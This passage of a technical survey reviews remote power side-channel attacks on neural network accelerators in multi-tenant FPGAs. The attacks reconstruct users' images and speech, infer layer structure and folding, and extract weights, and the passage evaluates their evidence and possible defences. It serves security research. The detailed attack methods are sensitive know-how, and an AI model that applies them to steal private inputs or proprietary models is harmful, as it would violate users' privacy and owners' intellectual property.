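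Timing matters because the attacker counts cycles to work out which pixel is being processed. Starting the count three cycles late in every run only shifts the picture by three pixels, but an error that varies between runs blurs the strokes when the runs are averaged. Moini and colleagues leave detecting the start to future work, and Etim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no existing work had fully solved this problem for a busy cloud.

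In their survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) object mainly that the victim has to submit the same image hundreds or thousands of times, which they say "might not be a very realistic scenario". Moini and colleagues have video surveillance in mind, where a fixed camera could supply enough frames. At 30 frames a second, 200 runs would take about 7 seconds and 6,000 would take 200 seconds. But averaging recovers whatever stays still during that time, which in surveillance footage is mostly the empty scene, and a person walking through it would blur.

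Consecutive frames also differ slightly because of camera noise. To imitate this, the group made 6,000 versions of the digit by randomly flipping the lowest bit of its pixels, and measured each version once. With flipping probabilities from 20% to 80%, the correlation on the ZCU104 stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.83 for identical images. The simulated noise therefore reduced the correlation only slightly, but the experiment did not test the effect of movement.

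An attacker might also need fewer repetitions if they averaged measurements from several kernels. Every inference passes the image through all 64 kernels, and Wei and colleagues found that the choice of kernel made little difference to the silhouette. Moini and colleagues used only the first kernel and do not report trying to average over more.

Two of the survey's other criticisms go too far. Méndez Real and Salvador write that the sensor must be next to the victim, but the measurements across the chip show that the attack also works from farther away, although the images get worse. They also write that the attacker must know the network's parameters, but the recovery steps never use the weights, and Moini and colleagues say the attacker doesn't need them. The attacker does need to know the width of the image, to arrange the readings into rows, and that the circuit takes in one pixel per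 cycle. Méndez Real and Salvador are right that this ties the attack to the line buffer, but Wei and colleagues had already noted that this design is popular in neural network accelerators. A circuit that processed many pixels in the same cycle would combine their dips into one reading, and this method could not separate them.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to ordinary networks, whose weights are not limited to −1 and +1. Etim and colleagues think ordinary networks would be harder to attack because binary weights produce especially strong and distinct power signatures. Moini and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks might leak more because they need multipliers, which could draw more power. Neither group compared the two kinds of network on the same hardware.

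### Plain backgrounds

MNIST suits the attack unusually well because its images are nearly black and white and most of their pixels are exactly 0. Moini and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the digits a uniform grey background. On the ZCU104, changing every background pixel from 0 to 1, an invisible change, lowered the denoised correlation from 0.82 to 0.62. With the background at 50, the correlation was 0.66. On the VCU118, it fell from 0.76 to between 0.63 and 0.70. The digits were still recognisable in every case.

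The group says the drop occurs because zeros cause little activity in the adder tree. This explanation seems incomplete. If only changes draw current, a constant background of 1 should draw about as little as a background of 0, because the adders receive the same inputs every cycle. Something else in the circuit probably contributes, but the experiment does not identify it.

The method has a more basic limit with detailed images. The group tried a coat, a dress, a pullover and a T-shirt from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same 28×28 format. The outlines came out clearly, but the patterns and folds inside them were missing. A threshold that sorts pixels into two classes cannot recover shading, and the filter that removes drift probably weakens large bright areas further. Wei and colleagues point out that the method fails altogether when the background is busy.

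An outline can still be sensitive. When Wei and colleagues applied their version of the attack to a mammogram (a breast X-ray) reduced to 168×84 pixels, the recovered silhouette was clear enough to suggest which part of the body the scan showed. They also tested a stronger attacker, who can first run known images through the same accelerator and record the power each pixel pattern draws under nine different kernels. Matching new measurements against this record recovered grey levels as well as outlines, and raised the share of recognisable digits from 81.6% to 89.8%. In the mammogram, it also showed the gradual brightening from the edge of the breast towards its centre. Both mammogram results relied on an oscilloscope, but later attackers used known images in the same way to interpret readings from sensors on the FPGA.

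## Reconstructing photographs and speech with trained models

The attack on handwritten digits turned sensor readings into pictures with a threshold and a few fixed rules. It worked only because the attacker knew that the circuit took in one pixel per clock cycle. Later attackers train a neural network to do the conversion. They run a copy of the victim's accelerator on their own board, feed it known inputs and record a power trace for each one. The network learns from these pairs to turn a trace back into an input, and the attacker then gives it traces from the victim's runs. The attacker does not have to work out which reading belongs to which pixel, so the method can also handle circuits that process many values at once. The drawback is that the network also learns what inputs usually look like, and its output mixes this with information from the trace.

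### Learning to draw digits from traces

Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues introduced this method for on-chip sensors in *Power2Picture* (2023). Meyers (2026), a co-author, reprints the paper in the dissertation *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they turned into a circuit with the open-source tool FINN. FINN gives each layer its own hardware and streams data from one layer to the next, so several layers run at the same time and their voltage dips overlap. Five TDCs on the same chip take two readings per victim clock cycle.

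The attacker's network, the generator, passes the trace through three fully connected layers. Three further layers then build up a 28×28 image from a coarse grid. During training, the generator adjusts its weights to minimise

L = MSE(g, o) + MSE(∂g/∂x, ∂o/∂x) + MSE(∂g/∂y, ∂o/∂y)

Here g is the generated image, o the original and MSE the mean squared difference. The last two terms penalise blur by comparing the steps between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically. If a row of the original is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the generator produces 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, the first term is only 0.06, but the horizontal term is 0.22. Huegle and colleagues found that the added terms improved the pictures significantly.

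They trained the generator on one board and attacked a second, which they kept in a climate chamber. They also recompiled the design for the second board, which changed the circuit's layout. They scored the recovered test images by giving them to a network that recognises the originals well. The table shows the better of two training variants.

| Data and victim | Originals recognised | Recovered images recognised |
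|---|---|---|
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1 board at 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1 at 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits, PYNQ-Z1, victim with different weights | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), PYNQ-Z1 | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| Digits, larger ZCU104 board | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| Digits, ZCU104, trained and attacked on the same board | 98.9% | 73.0% |

The test on 10,000 images is much stronger evidence than a few recovered digits. The attack also needs far fewer runs. Meyers's *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* describes it as recovering an input from a single trace, whereas the threshold method averaged thousands. The ZCU104 results are less encouraging for an attacker, since cloud FPGAs are larger still. Huegle and colleagues think the signal is weaker there, and moving to a second board lowered the result by another 18 percentage points.

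Recognition scores can overstate how much of the image the attacker recovers. A generator that drew the same 4 whenever the victim processed a 4 would score almost perfectly, even though it recovered only the digit's class. Huegle and colleagues therefore also measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. The digits averaged 0.62 in the best case and the clothing 0.38. The reconstructed digits appear to preserve much of the individual handwriting, while the clothing images preserve much less of the original detail.

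### From digits to colour photographs

Etim and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 categories. They shrank each photograph to 224×224 pixels, 64 times as many as in a digit, with separate values for red, green and blue. The victim was one of the 64 filters in the first convolution layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, running on a PYNQ-Z2 development board. The filter used fractional weights rather than binary ones. A TDC on the same chip collected about 42 readings for each of the 222×222 output pixels.

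How much colour the attacker can recover depends on how the accelerator schedules its work. If it processes the three colours at the same time, their dips merge and the attacker gets only a grey picture. If it processes them one after another to save hardware, the attacker can record each colour separately. Etim and colleagues tried both schedules. They enlarged the grey pictures to the size of the original photographs and coloured them with existing software, in either order. The pictures from separate colour traces only needed enlarging.

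This attack optimistically assumes that the readings follow brightness. Simple test patterns showed that the measurement was coarse. Large black and white areas were reconstructed clearly, but fine checkerboards broke up and smooth grey gradients turned into bands.

On five photographs, the attacks reached a mean SSIM of 0.42. Shrinking the originals to 222×222 and enlarging them again, with no attack involved, gives 0.78, so most of the loss comes from other causes. The second measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), follows from the root-mean-square error of the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

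PSNR = −20·log₁₀(RMSE)

The attacks averaged 14.4 decibels, an error of about 19% of the full brightness range. Resizing alone gave 28.3 decibels, or about 4%.

### Recovered detail and invented detail

The coloured pictures look more convincing than these scores suggest, because the colouring software adds detail that the attacker never measured. *Multimodal Image Colorization* (2026) notes that one grey picture can have many acceptable colourings. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) describes the algorithm in one of the two colouring tools that Etim and colleagues used. The algorithm is designed to produce colours that could fool a viewer rather than the true ones. In the paper's tests, people took the artificial colours for the real ones 32% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

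Suppose one victim submits a photograph of a red car, with the colour values (200, 0, 0), and another submits the same photograph with a green car, (0, 102, 0). The usual conversion to grey, 0.299·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B, gives 60 for both. An attacker who recovers the grey picture perfectly gets the same result twice, and software that adds colour might paint both cars red. Both pictures would look real and one would be right, but the attacker would have learned nothing about the colour of either car. Showing leakage therefore requires comparing the output with the true input and checking whether the output changes when the secret changes, because a realistic picture is not evidence of leakage.

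Etim and colleagues scored each grey recovery and its coloured version against the original colour photograph. Colouring lowered mean PSNR from 14.25 to 14.21 decibels and left mean SSIM at 0.417. On three of the five photographs, it made both scores worse. The researchers conclude that the software invented essentially all of the colour.

When the three colours were measured separately, the colour in the result did come from the sensor. This improved the scores on the three photographs with substantial colour, but the mean PSNR across all five rose only to about 14.8 decibels. Measurement noise remained a much larger problem than missing colour.

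### Classifying photographs by Hamming weight

An attacker may only want to know what a picture shows. Etim and colleagues note that for a medical service, for example, the category "malignant" would be sensitive even without the picture. Their other attack therefore uses the Hamming weight of each pixel without reconstructing its brightness. They multiply the weight by 31, which stretches the range from 0–8 to 0–248, and train ordinary image classifiers on the result. Photographs in this form look strange because similar shades can have very different weights, but their outlines largely survive.

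Five classifiers were trained on the Hamming weights of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. On 50,000 other images, they chose the right category out of 1,000 between 58.6% and 74.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The best classifier, ConvNeXt, reaches 84.1% on normal photographs, so an attacker who knew the Hamming weights perfectly could get most of the accuracy possible with the pictures themselves.

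However, software computed the exact Hamming weights of the 50,000 images, which never went through an FPGA. The hardware test used nine photographs because each took about 33 minutes to record over the slow connection to the board. Each of the six high-contrast photographs was identified by at least one classifier, but no classifier identified any of the three low-contrast ones. An attacker would not know which classifier to believe, though, so the results for single classifiers matter more. The best, ResNeXt, identified four of the nine. ConvNeXt, which did best in software, identified two.

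The hardware test also gave the attacker several advantages:

| In the experiment | On a shared FPGA in service |
|---|---|
| One filter of the first layer runs alone | The other filters and layers also draw current |
| The victim's clock runs at 25 MHz and the sensor's at 50 MHz | Accelerators usually run at 100 to 300 MHz, which leaves fewer readings per pixel |
| The victim's circuit draws extra power according to each pixel's Hamming weight | A tenant has no reason to add this |
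| The sensor starts recording with the layer | The attacker has to detect the start |
| The attacker knows the network and how the circuit schedules its work | The attacker may first have to find this out |
| No other tenants are active | Their circuits add noise |
| The victim processes each image twice, so the sensor can record one half at a time | The attacker needs a repeat or more memory for readings |

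The extra power is the most serious of these, because it strengthens the signal that the attack measures. Etim and colleagues argue that it only enlarges an existing leak, and that more measurements or a better sensor could replace it. This is plausible, but they did not test the attack without the extra power. The experiment shows that Hamming weights are useful to an attacker, but gives only weak evidence that an attacker could steal them from a normal accelerator.

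### Replacing pixel values as a defence

Since low-contrast pictures resisted the attack, Etim and colleagues tried to protect the others by changing their pixels before the convolution. A fixed table replaces each value i with another value j that has a different Hamming weight and lies within a budget of 30, 60 or 90 brightness levels. Among the candidates, the table uses the one that maximises

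|j − i| / |HW(j) − HW(i)|

where HW is the Hamming weight. With a budget of 30, a pixel of 100 (01100100, weight 3) becomes 130 (10000010, weight 2). The attacker sees a change of one step out of eight, while the victim's own classifier sees a pixel that is 30 levels brighter. This is nearly the opposite of what a defender wants, and it happens across the whole table. At this budget, the average change is 29 brightness levels but only one step of Hamming weight.

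On the six high-contrast photographs, the defence cut the number of correct answers from 16 to 6 out of 42, counting all the attacker's trained classifiers, including two versions each of two models. But on the 50,000 images, it reduced the victim's accuracy far more than the attacker's. With a budget of 30, a VGG-19 victim's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while the VGG-19 attacker's fell from 63.6% to 60.6%. With a budget of 90, the victim's accuracy was 2.4% and the attacker's was 52.9%.

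An attacker who knows about the defence can do better still by applying its table, which is the same for every picture, to the training images and retraining the classifier on the result. Etim and colleagues did this with a short round of additional training. At the largest budget, all five classifiers improved, and the accuracy of the worst affected, a vision transformer, rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. At the smaller budgets there was little accuracy to regain.

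They suggest a rule that changes the Hamming weight a lot and the brightness only a little, for example by replacing 128 with 127. At a budget of 30, it would shift the weight by 3.5 steps and the brightness by 15.6 levels on average. They haven't tested it, and an attacker could retrain against that table too. Random replacements that change with every picture would be harder to learn.

Meyers changes the victim's network instead of its input. Training simulates the network's power traces and penalises leakage, which reduced the success of input reconstruction by about 66%.

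### Recovering spoken words

Sound is harder to reconstruct than an image of a digit because the inputs are larger and more varied. In *Talking Traces*, Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori (2026) attacked two speech recognisers trained on one-second recordings of 35 words, such as "left", "stop" and "seven", by 2,618 speakers. One recogniser takes in a spectrogram, an 80×81 grid showing how loud each range of frequencies is at each moment. The grid has about eight times as many values as an MNIST digit. The other recogniser takes in the sound wave itself, as 8,000 successive values.

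Both victims are complete FINN accelerators running at 50 MHz, which are more realistic targets than a single filter. The attacker has four routing-delay sensors on the same chip. The attacker's network compresses a trace into 256 numbers and builds a spectrogram from them. A diffusion model trained to turn noisy spectrograms into clean ones step by step then refines this spectrogram, and standard software converts it to sound.

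On the PYNQ-Z2, the victim's recogniser identified 81.0% of the words recovered from single traces, compared with 92.2% of the original recordings and 2.9% expected from guessing. Averaging ten traces raised the score only to 81.5%, so the attacker's network handled noise in the traces well. On the larger ZCU104, the score from single traces was 62.7%. Loud noise across all frequencies in the recording defeated the attack, but in the examples shown it also defeated the victim's recogniser.

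The diffusion model raises the same doubt as the colouring software, since it too was trained on what its output should look like. Here, though, the score depends on whether the recogniser identifies the right word. On single traces, the refinement raised that score by 5.2 percentage points on the smaller board and 6.8 on the larger. On the larger board, it also raised the mean squared error of the spectrograms from 0.0045 to 0.0051. The refinement apparently made the words clearer without making every part of the sound more accurate.

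Reibold and colleagues also tested whether the attacker's network only picks from words it has memorised. In seven experiments, they left five words out of its training and then tested it on all 35. The average score was 74.4%. They don't report a separate score for the omitted words, but if the other 30 still scored 81% and all words were equally common, the omitted ones would have scored about 35%. That is much lower than the score for familiar words but far better than guessing, so the network recovers some of the sound itself.

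The attack on the sound wave was much weaker, with at most 35.8% of words recognised. It recovered the timing and loudness of sounds, but not their individual frequencies.

The results also depended on the sensor. When the victim was part of the spectrogram accelerator, routing-delay sensors gave 70.5% from single traces and TDCs gave 60.0%. The attacker in these tests knew the accelerator and the network's exact weights, and a signal from the accelerator marked the start of each run. Reibold and colleagues say that differences between the attacker's and the victim's boards, noise from other tenants, and retrained weights remain difficulties.

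### How the circuit's design affects the leak

FINN lets a designer build the same network in different ways, and these choices affect how much the network leaks about its inputs. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) compared several versions on a ZCU104 in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*. They used an oscilloscope and an electromagnetic probe on the back of the board, so their attacker needs physical access. An earlier study, *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025), found similar leakage on the same type of board.

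Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a trace which of ten categories, such as aeroplane or dog, the victim's input belonged to, without trying to reconstruct the picture itself. With FINN's automatic settings, the classifier was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Liu and colleagues then varied which components of the circuit store data and do arithmetic. Using look-up tables for both gave the lowest accuracy, 34.6%. The three versions with dedicated memory blocks, dedicated arithmetic blocks or both gave 38.1% to 39.6%. With about 1,000 test traces, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the lower figure for look-up tables is only suggestive, and the differences among the other three are within sampling error. Liu and colleagues suspect that look-up tables use less power, but they have not tested this.

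Folding had a larger effect. The more a layer is folded, the less hardware it uses and the more times it reuses that hardware in sequence, instead of doing the work in parallel.

| Folding | Category identified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

High folding roughly halved the classifier's accuracy but made the accelerator 13 times slower. It also moved the strongest emissions to another part of the board, where Liu and colleagues had to place the probe. An on-chip sensor responds to the supply voltage and might show a different pattern. Sequential work can even help an attacker who knows the schedule. It helped with the digits because each cycle handled one pixel, and with the photographs because separate processing exposed the colours. Folding is therefore an uncertain defence against a tenant on the same chip.

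A classifier trained on one version of the circuit usually reached only about 10% accuracy on the others. This protects a victim only if the attacker cannot identify the version. A separate network distinguished four versions by their traces without error. Attackers can also use on-chip sensors to recover the folding of a FINN network.

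## Reading a network's layers, parallelism and weights

A tenant with a sensor can also try to steal the network itself, including its structure (the list of layers with their types and sizes) and its weights (the values set during training). Another secret is the accelerator's hardware mapping, which is how it divides the work among its circuits, including the folding.

### What a thief could gain

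The weights are the most valuable part to steal, because an attacker who has both the weights and the structure has a working copy of the network without paying to train it.

A thief who recovers only a network's structure still saves design work. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an image classifier, in *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*. They trained two networks on the same 200 categories of small photographs, one with the original structure and one with the recovered structure, which contained a few mistakes. The original's first choice was correct 31% of the time and the copy's 24%. The correct category was among the original's top five choices 57% of the time and the copy's 55%. The copy was therefore useful, but the thief would have needed training data.

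A copy of the victim's network with the right structure also helps with other attacks. In *Mercury*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) altered images until the images fooled such a copy. The same images fooled the victim's network more often when the copy shared its structure.

An attacker needs to know the folding to train a classifier for the right version of the circuit and to work out the size of a layer, though the folding has no value of its own.

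Much of this information is often already public. Etim and colleagues note that many customers use well-known structures such as VGG. If the accelerator also comes from a public tool, the hardware mapping is effectively public too, and an attacker learns only which standard network the victim runs. Weights are more likely to be secret, because a company that trains a standard network on its own data produces weights nobody else has.

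### Instructions that show in the trace

The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open-source circuit that works like a processor and can run many different networks. A compiler translates each network into instructions that load data, multiply matrices, do simpler arithmetic and store results. In *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (2021), Tian, Moini and colleagues placed a TDC next to a VTA on a ZC706 development board. Their victims were two public image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNet.

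The compiler bundles instructions into groups, and one layer can need many groups. The FPGA computed 16 of ResNet-18's 18 layers in 307 groups, and 26 of MobileNet's 28 layers in 210. An attacker therefore has to work out which groups belong to which layer.

Tian and colleagues first ran single types of instruction, and each type produced a trace with a clearly different shape. They then varied the size of the matrix multiplications, which depends on how many inputs are processed together and on the number of input and output channels. (A channel is one map of numbers, such as the red part of a picture or the output of one kernel.) The number of peaks in the trace matched the number of input channels. The gap between peaks grew linearly with the number of output channels, and the depth of the swings depended mainly on how many inputs the VTA processed together.

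The same features separate the four common convolution layers of ResNet-18:

| Output size | Filters | Average swing in the sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 64 | 4.72 |
| 28×28 | 128 | 5.07 |
| 14×14 | 256 | 7.88 |
| 7×7 | 512 | 13.30 |

The input values hardly affected the readings, so the attacker can average runs on different inputs and the victim doesn't have to repeat any. This makes the attack easier than recovering an image. Tian and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each instruction group. At that rate, covering all 307 groups of ResNet-18 would take 15,350 runs, which a busy service could complete quickly.

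The evidence is weaker than it looks because they report no error rates. They show that the traces differ and explain how an attacker could estimate sizes from them, but they did not test how often those estimates would be right.

### Pauses between layers

Zhang and colleagues measured the power draw of a victim's accelerator on a ZedBoard development board by adding up the counts from 20 ring oscillators. Ring oscillators are too slow to follow single clock cycles, but a whole layer lasts long enough for thousands of readings. The accelerator computed one layer at a time and paused before each one while the processor delivered that layer's settings and weights. It drew less power during these pauses.

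The attack has three steps, each using XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The first step labels each reading as part of a layer or part of a pause. The classifier was right on only 61.8% of single readings, but a majority vote over 300 neighbouring readings raised its accuracy to 96.6%. Counting the stretches between pauses gives the number of layers.

In the second step, the classifier decides whether each stretch is a convolution, a fully connected layer or a pooling layer, which shrinks the maps. It made no mistakes on the test data. The third step estimates the layer's settings from the amount and pattern of work. A convolution layer needs

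W² · F² · D_in · D_out

multiplications, where W is the width of the output map, F the width of the filter, and D_in and D_out the numbers of input and output channels. This total does not identify the layer by itself. With the same input channels and output width, 100 filters of 3×3 need as many multiplications as 36 filters of 5×5. The classifier therefore uses 28 statistical features of the trace, and it chooses only among settings that occurred in its training data. It got between 93% and 97% of the filter sizes, filter counts, strides (the step by which the window moves) and neuron counts right. A neuron is a unit that computes one weighted sum.

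Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 30 variants of AlexNet and then attacked three complete networks. They score the share of layers and settings that the attack gets right:

| Victim | Correct |
|---|---|
| Five fully connected layers | 100% |
| AlexNet | 91.4% |
| VGG16 | 94.5% |

The VGG16 result is the most informative because this network was not a variant of any network in the training data. The result includes a correction step that uses known constraints on layer sizes. Without that step, the score was 91.8%. The mistakes on AlexNet included 128 filters instead of 96 and a 3×3 filter instead of a 5×5 one.

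A second program doing matrix multiplication on the same chip lowered the first step's accuracy from 96.6% to 89.4%. Confining all the oscillators to one region, as a cloud provider would, lowered it to 86.6%. The group did not repeat the later steps under these conditions, so the effect on the final result is unknown. The attack also relies on the pauses, which not every accelerator has.

### Reading the whole network from one trace

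Yan and colleagues trained a network to turn a long trace into a short series of layers, much as speech recognition software turns a recording into words, so they didn't have to split the trace by hand. They attacked NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia that loads the settings for the next layer while it computes the current one, which blurs the boundaries between layers. A single run produced more than 300,000 sensor readings.

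The evaluation used 160 random networks with 2 to 16 layers each. The possible layers were 12 kinds of convolution, four kinds of pooling, five sizes of fully connected layer, and ReLU and softmax layers, which apply simple functions to the results. The attack had to tell the 12 convolutions apart, but it only had to recognise that a layer was pooling or fully connected, not identify its size. The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence of layers, divided by the true number of layers. One wrong layer in a ten-layer network is a 10% error.

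The best model had an error rate of 2% on test traces when the inputs were digits and about 15% when they were small colour photographs. None of these test results supports the error below 1% reported in the abstract. The description also suggests that the test traces came from the same 160 networks as the training traces. If so, the model may partly have recognised networks from its training data, and its error on a new network could be higher.

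Moving the sensor was a bigger problem. In a separate test, the error was 14% with the sensor in its original place and between 25% and 51% in five other places. Adding some training traces from each of those places reduced it to between 15% and 23%. An attacker who can't choose where the sensor goes would need to collect training traces from several positions.

### Finding the start on Amazon's F1

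These experiments ran on local boards. An attacker in a cloud would first have to find the victim's computation, a problem that Tian, Moini and colleagues tackled on an F1 server in *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs* (2023). As in the earlier F1 experiments, the attacker and victim were parts of one design.

On F1, a VTA spends most of its time waiting for data. With small 16×16 matrices, about 190 million clock cycles passed between the first data transfer and the start of the computation. At 125 MHz this is 1.5 seconds, while the computation takes up only about a quarter of a millisecond of the trace. The sensor took 25 million readings a second, so an attacker who stored every reading would collect about 38 million before the computation began.

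The group therefore built a compressed TDC, which stores a reading and its time only if the reading is below a chosen level. This leaves out most readings, which are just noise around the idle value, so the memory can cover the accelerator's entire run, from the first transfer to the result.

The long traces showed two large voltage dips. The first came when the server began sending data through the shell to the FPGA's memory, and the second when the accelerator began to compute. The group used these dips as an automatic trigger, so the sensor waited for the first, then the second, and then recorded in detail. The resulting trace looked very similar to one that the group recorded with a direct wire from the victim to the sensor.

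The compressed sensor was tested on three accelerators. It clearly showed the activity of the VTA and of a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, although the array's large dips coincided with data moving between the shell and the customer's logic. The third accelerator added two lists of numbers, and its activity could not be distinguished from noise. Adding is much less work than multiplying matrices, so the circuit draws less current.

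The waiting time also leaks information. It ranged from 1.5 seconds for the smallest matrices to 20 seconds for the largest, and depended on their shape as well as their size. An attacker could measure it without seeing any detail of the computation.

This is the best evidence so far that an attacker can find the right moment to record without the victim's help, but it is incomplete. The attacker has to find suitable trigger levels by trial and error, and another tenant's transfers could cause similar dips. Tian and colleagues say the automatically triggered traces are good enough to reveal matrix sizes, but they don't report recovering any.

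### Why folding hides the size of a layer

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, says that counting layers from repeated patterns becomes harder on parallel hardware such as FPGAs. Accelerators built with the FINN tool are a good example, because their layers all run at the same time and leave no pauses to count. The survey does not examine how folding affects layer counting.

Folding adds a second difficulty. If a layer of 64 neurons has 16 processing elements, each computes four neurons in turn, giving a folding factor of 4. A layer of 32 neurons with a folding factor of 2 also has 16 elements. The two layers do a similar amount of work in any one cycle, so a short stretch of the trace may look much the same for both. An attacker who knows the folding factor can multiply it by the number of elements to get the number of neurons.

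In 2022, Meyers, Gnad and Tahoori tested whether a classifier could identify the number of neurons per hidden layer in small FINN networks, which had 16, 20, 32 or 64. A classifier trained on unfolded layers identified their size perfectly. On folded layers, it was right 48% of the time on the same board and 44% on a second board. The group then recovered the folding factor first and trained a separate classifier for each factor. In the case they report, with a factor of 4, this gave the right number of neurons every time on the second board.

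Meyers later summarised the gain as going from 44% to 100%, but this comparison is a little unfair to the simpler method. A single classifier whose training data included folded layers reached 79% on the second board, so knowing the folding added 21 percentage points over a reasonable alternative.

The folding was easy to recover. The group used five TDCs on PYNQ-Z1 boards, averaged traces over 100 runs on different images, and tested 26 combinations of network and folding. On the second board, the classifier identified between 98% and 100% of the folding factors, even in networks whose neuron counts were missing from its training data. It still identified at least 93% of them with the second board at temperatures from 0 to 70 °C.

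However, a classifier trained only on fully connected networks identified only 36% of the foldings in a convolutional one, and the group had to include convolutional layers in the training data to fix this. The accelerator also sent the sensor a signal when each layer was active. The group report that Zhang and colleagues' method finds these times in FINN circuits too, with occasional small errors.

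### Parallelism and precision in under a second

The 2022 attack recorded each run from its beginning, when the accelerator was empty. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) attacked a more realistic target, a FINN accelerator that was already full, with each layer working on a different image. The processor on the same chip was running Linux and added noise.

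They built the same five-layer digit recogniser in eight versions on a PYNQ-Z2 board. Each version combined one of four degrees of parallelism with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. The attacker knew all eight versions and had to identify which one the victim was using. They recorded 800 traces for each version and used a fifth of them for testing.

Each trace had about 129,000 readings. Principal component analysis reduced these to 40 numbers that captured the main differences between traces. Two classifiers then used these numbers to identify the parallelism and the precision. With single traces, they were right 96.7% of the time on average. Averaging four traces, each from a different image, raised this to 99.96%.

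The analysis took 0.42 seconds for one trace and 0.79 seconds for four, excluding recording time. The statistical features Meyers's group used took about 111 seconds per trace on the same computer. Preparing the attack took 20 seconds instead of 4.6 hours. This speed matters little for a single theft, but it lets an attacker try many more possible versions.

Some of the accuracy may come from how the group cut the traces. Each trace began the same number of readings after the accelerator had started, so traces of the same version lined up. An attacker who started recording at a random moment would probably do worse, because the traces would not line up and principal component analysis compares readings at fixed positions. Unlike Meyers's group, this group did not test a second board.

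### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

In *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* (2022), Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues used correlation power analysis, the method that recovers AES keys, to recover the weights of a binarized network. The circuit they attacked processes one input per cycle, adding it to a running sum if the weight is +1 and subtracting it if the weight is −1. The attacker knows the inputs and tries to determine whether the circuit added or subtracted each one.

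The power depends on how many bits of the running sum change. Suppose the attacker already knows that the first weight is +1 and wants the second one. For three different inputs, the two guesses predict these changes:

| First input | Second input | Bits changed if the weight is +1 | Bits changed if the weight is −1 | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 (from 9 to 12) | 4 (from 9 to 6) | 116 |
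| 6 | 2 | 3 (from 6 to 8) | 1 (from 6 to 4) | 119 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 (from 10 to 11) | 2 (from 10 to 9) | 118 |

The predictions for −1 have a correlation of −1 with the readings, because every extra bit lowers the reading by one. The predictions for +1 have a correlation of 0.33, which is weaker and has the wrong sign. The attacker concludes that the weight is −1. Real readings are far noisier, so the attacker needs thousands of inputs to tell the guesses apart.

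Dubey and colleagues guessed three weights together, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. They ran the circuit on a Sakura-X, a board designed for power measurements, and recorded traces with both an oscilloscope and an on-chip TDC. The right guess stood out with 99.99% confidence after 400 traces from the oscilloscope and 25,000 from the TDC.

The remote attack needed 62.5 times as many traces as the oscilloscope attack. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the TDC's correlation must have been about an eighth as strong as the oscilloscope's. At 1,000 runs a second, collecting 25,000 traces would take 25 seconds.

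But the paper shows the experiment recovering only the first three weights, which amount to three bits, and doesn't give the network's size. The signal from one arithmetic unit was also too weak, so the group put 256 copies of it on the chip, all doing the same calculation at once. The recording started at the same time as the victim's computation.

### What a larger network would require

The first layer of Meyers's 64-neuron digit network has 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights. If they were all −1 or +1, guessing them three at a time would take about 134,000 guesses. A computer could easily make that many, so the number of guesses is not the obstacle. Each run uses every weight, so an attacker could use the same set of traces to recover all of them, if the sensor can store the whole run.

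The weak signal is a much bigger problem. Dubey and colleagues expect the attack to work with fewer copies if the attacker collects more traces, but did not test this. As a rough estimate, a single unit would produce 1/256 of the signal, so with the same noise the attacker would need 256² times as many traces, or about 1.6 billion. At 1,000 runs a second, collecting them would take about 19 days.

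The many arithmetic units in a real accelerator use different weights. If 256 of them work in the same cycle, the total voltage dip may be as deep as in the experiment, but each weight causes only a small part of it, and the other units add noise. Heavy folding would help the attacker because fewer units work at once. Meyers also considers weights much harder to extract than structure, especially from highly parallel accelerators.

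Each prediction depends on the running sum, so one wrong weight also spoils the predictions for all later weights of that neuron. An attacker might notice that no guess fits any more and go back. To attack the second layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs, which are the first layer's outputs, from the weights recovered so far. Eight-bit weights add further work because each has 256 possible values instead of two.

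All this assumes that the attacker knows the inputs. A customer of the victim's service could submit their own images. For attackers who can't, Dubey and colleagues suggest first recovering the inputs through the power supply. The recovered digits described earlier would probably not be good enough, because they are only black and white, and predicting the bit changes requires exact pixel values. Zhang and colleagues tried to do without known inputs on a tiny binarized network with layers of 3, 2 and 2 neurons. Their classifier was right less than half the time, and random guessing would do as well for a single binary weight.

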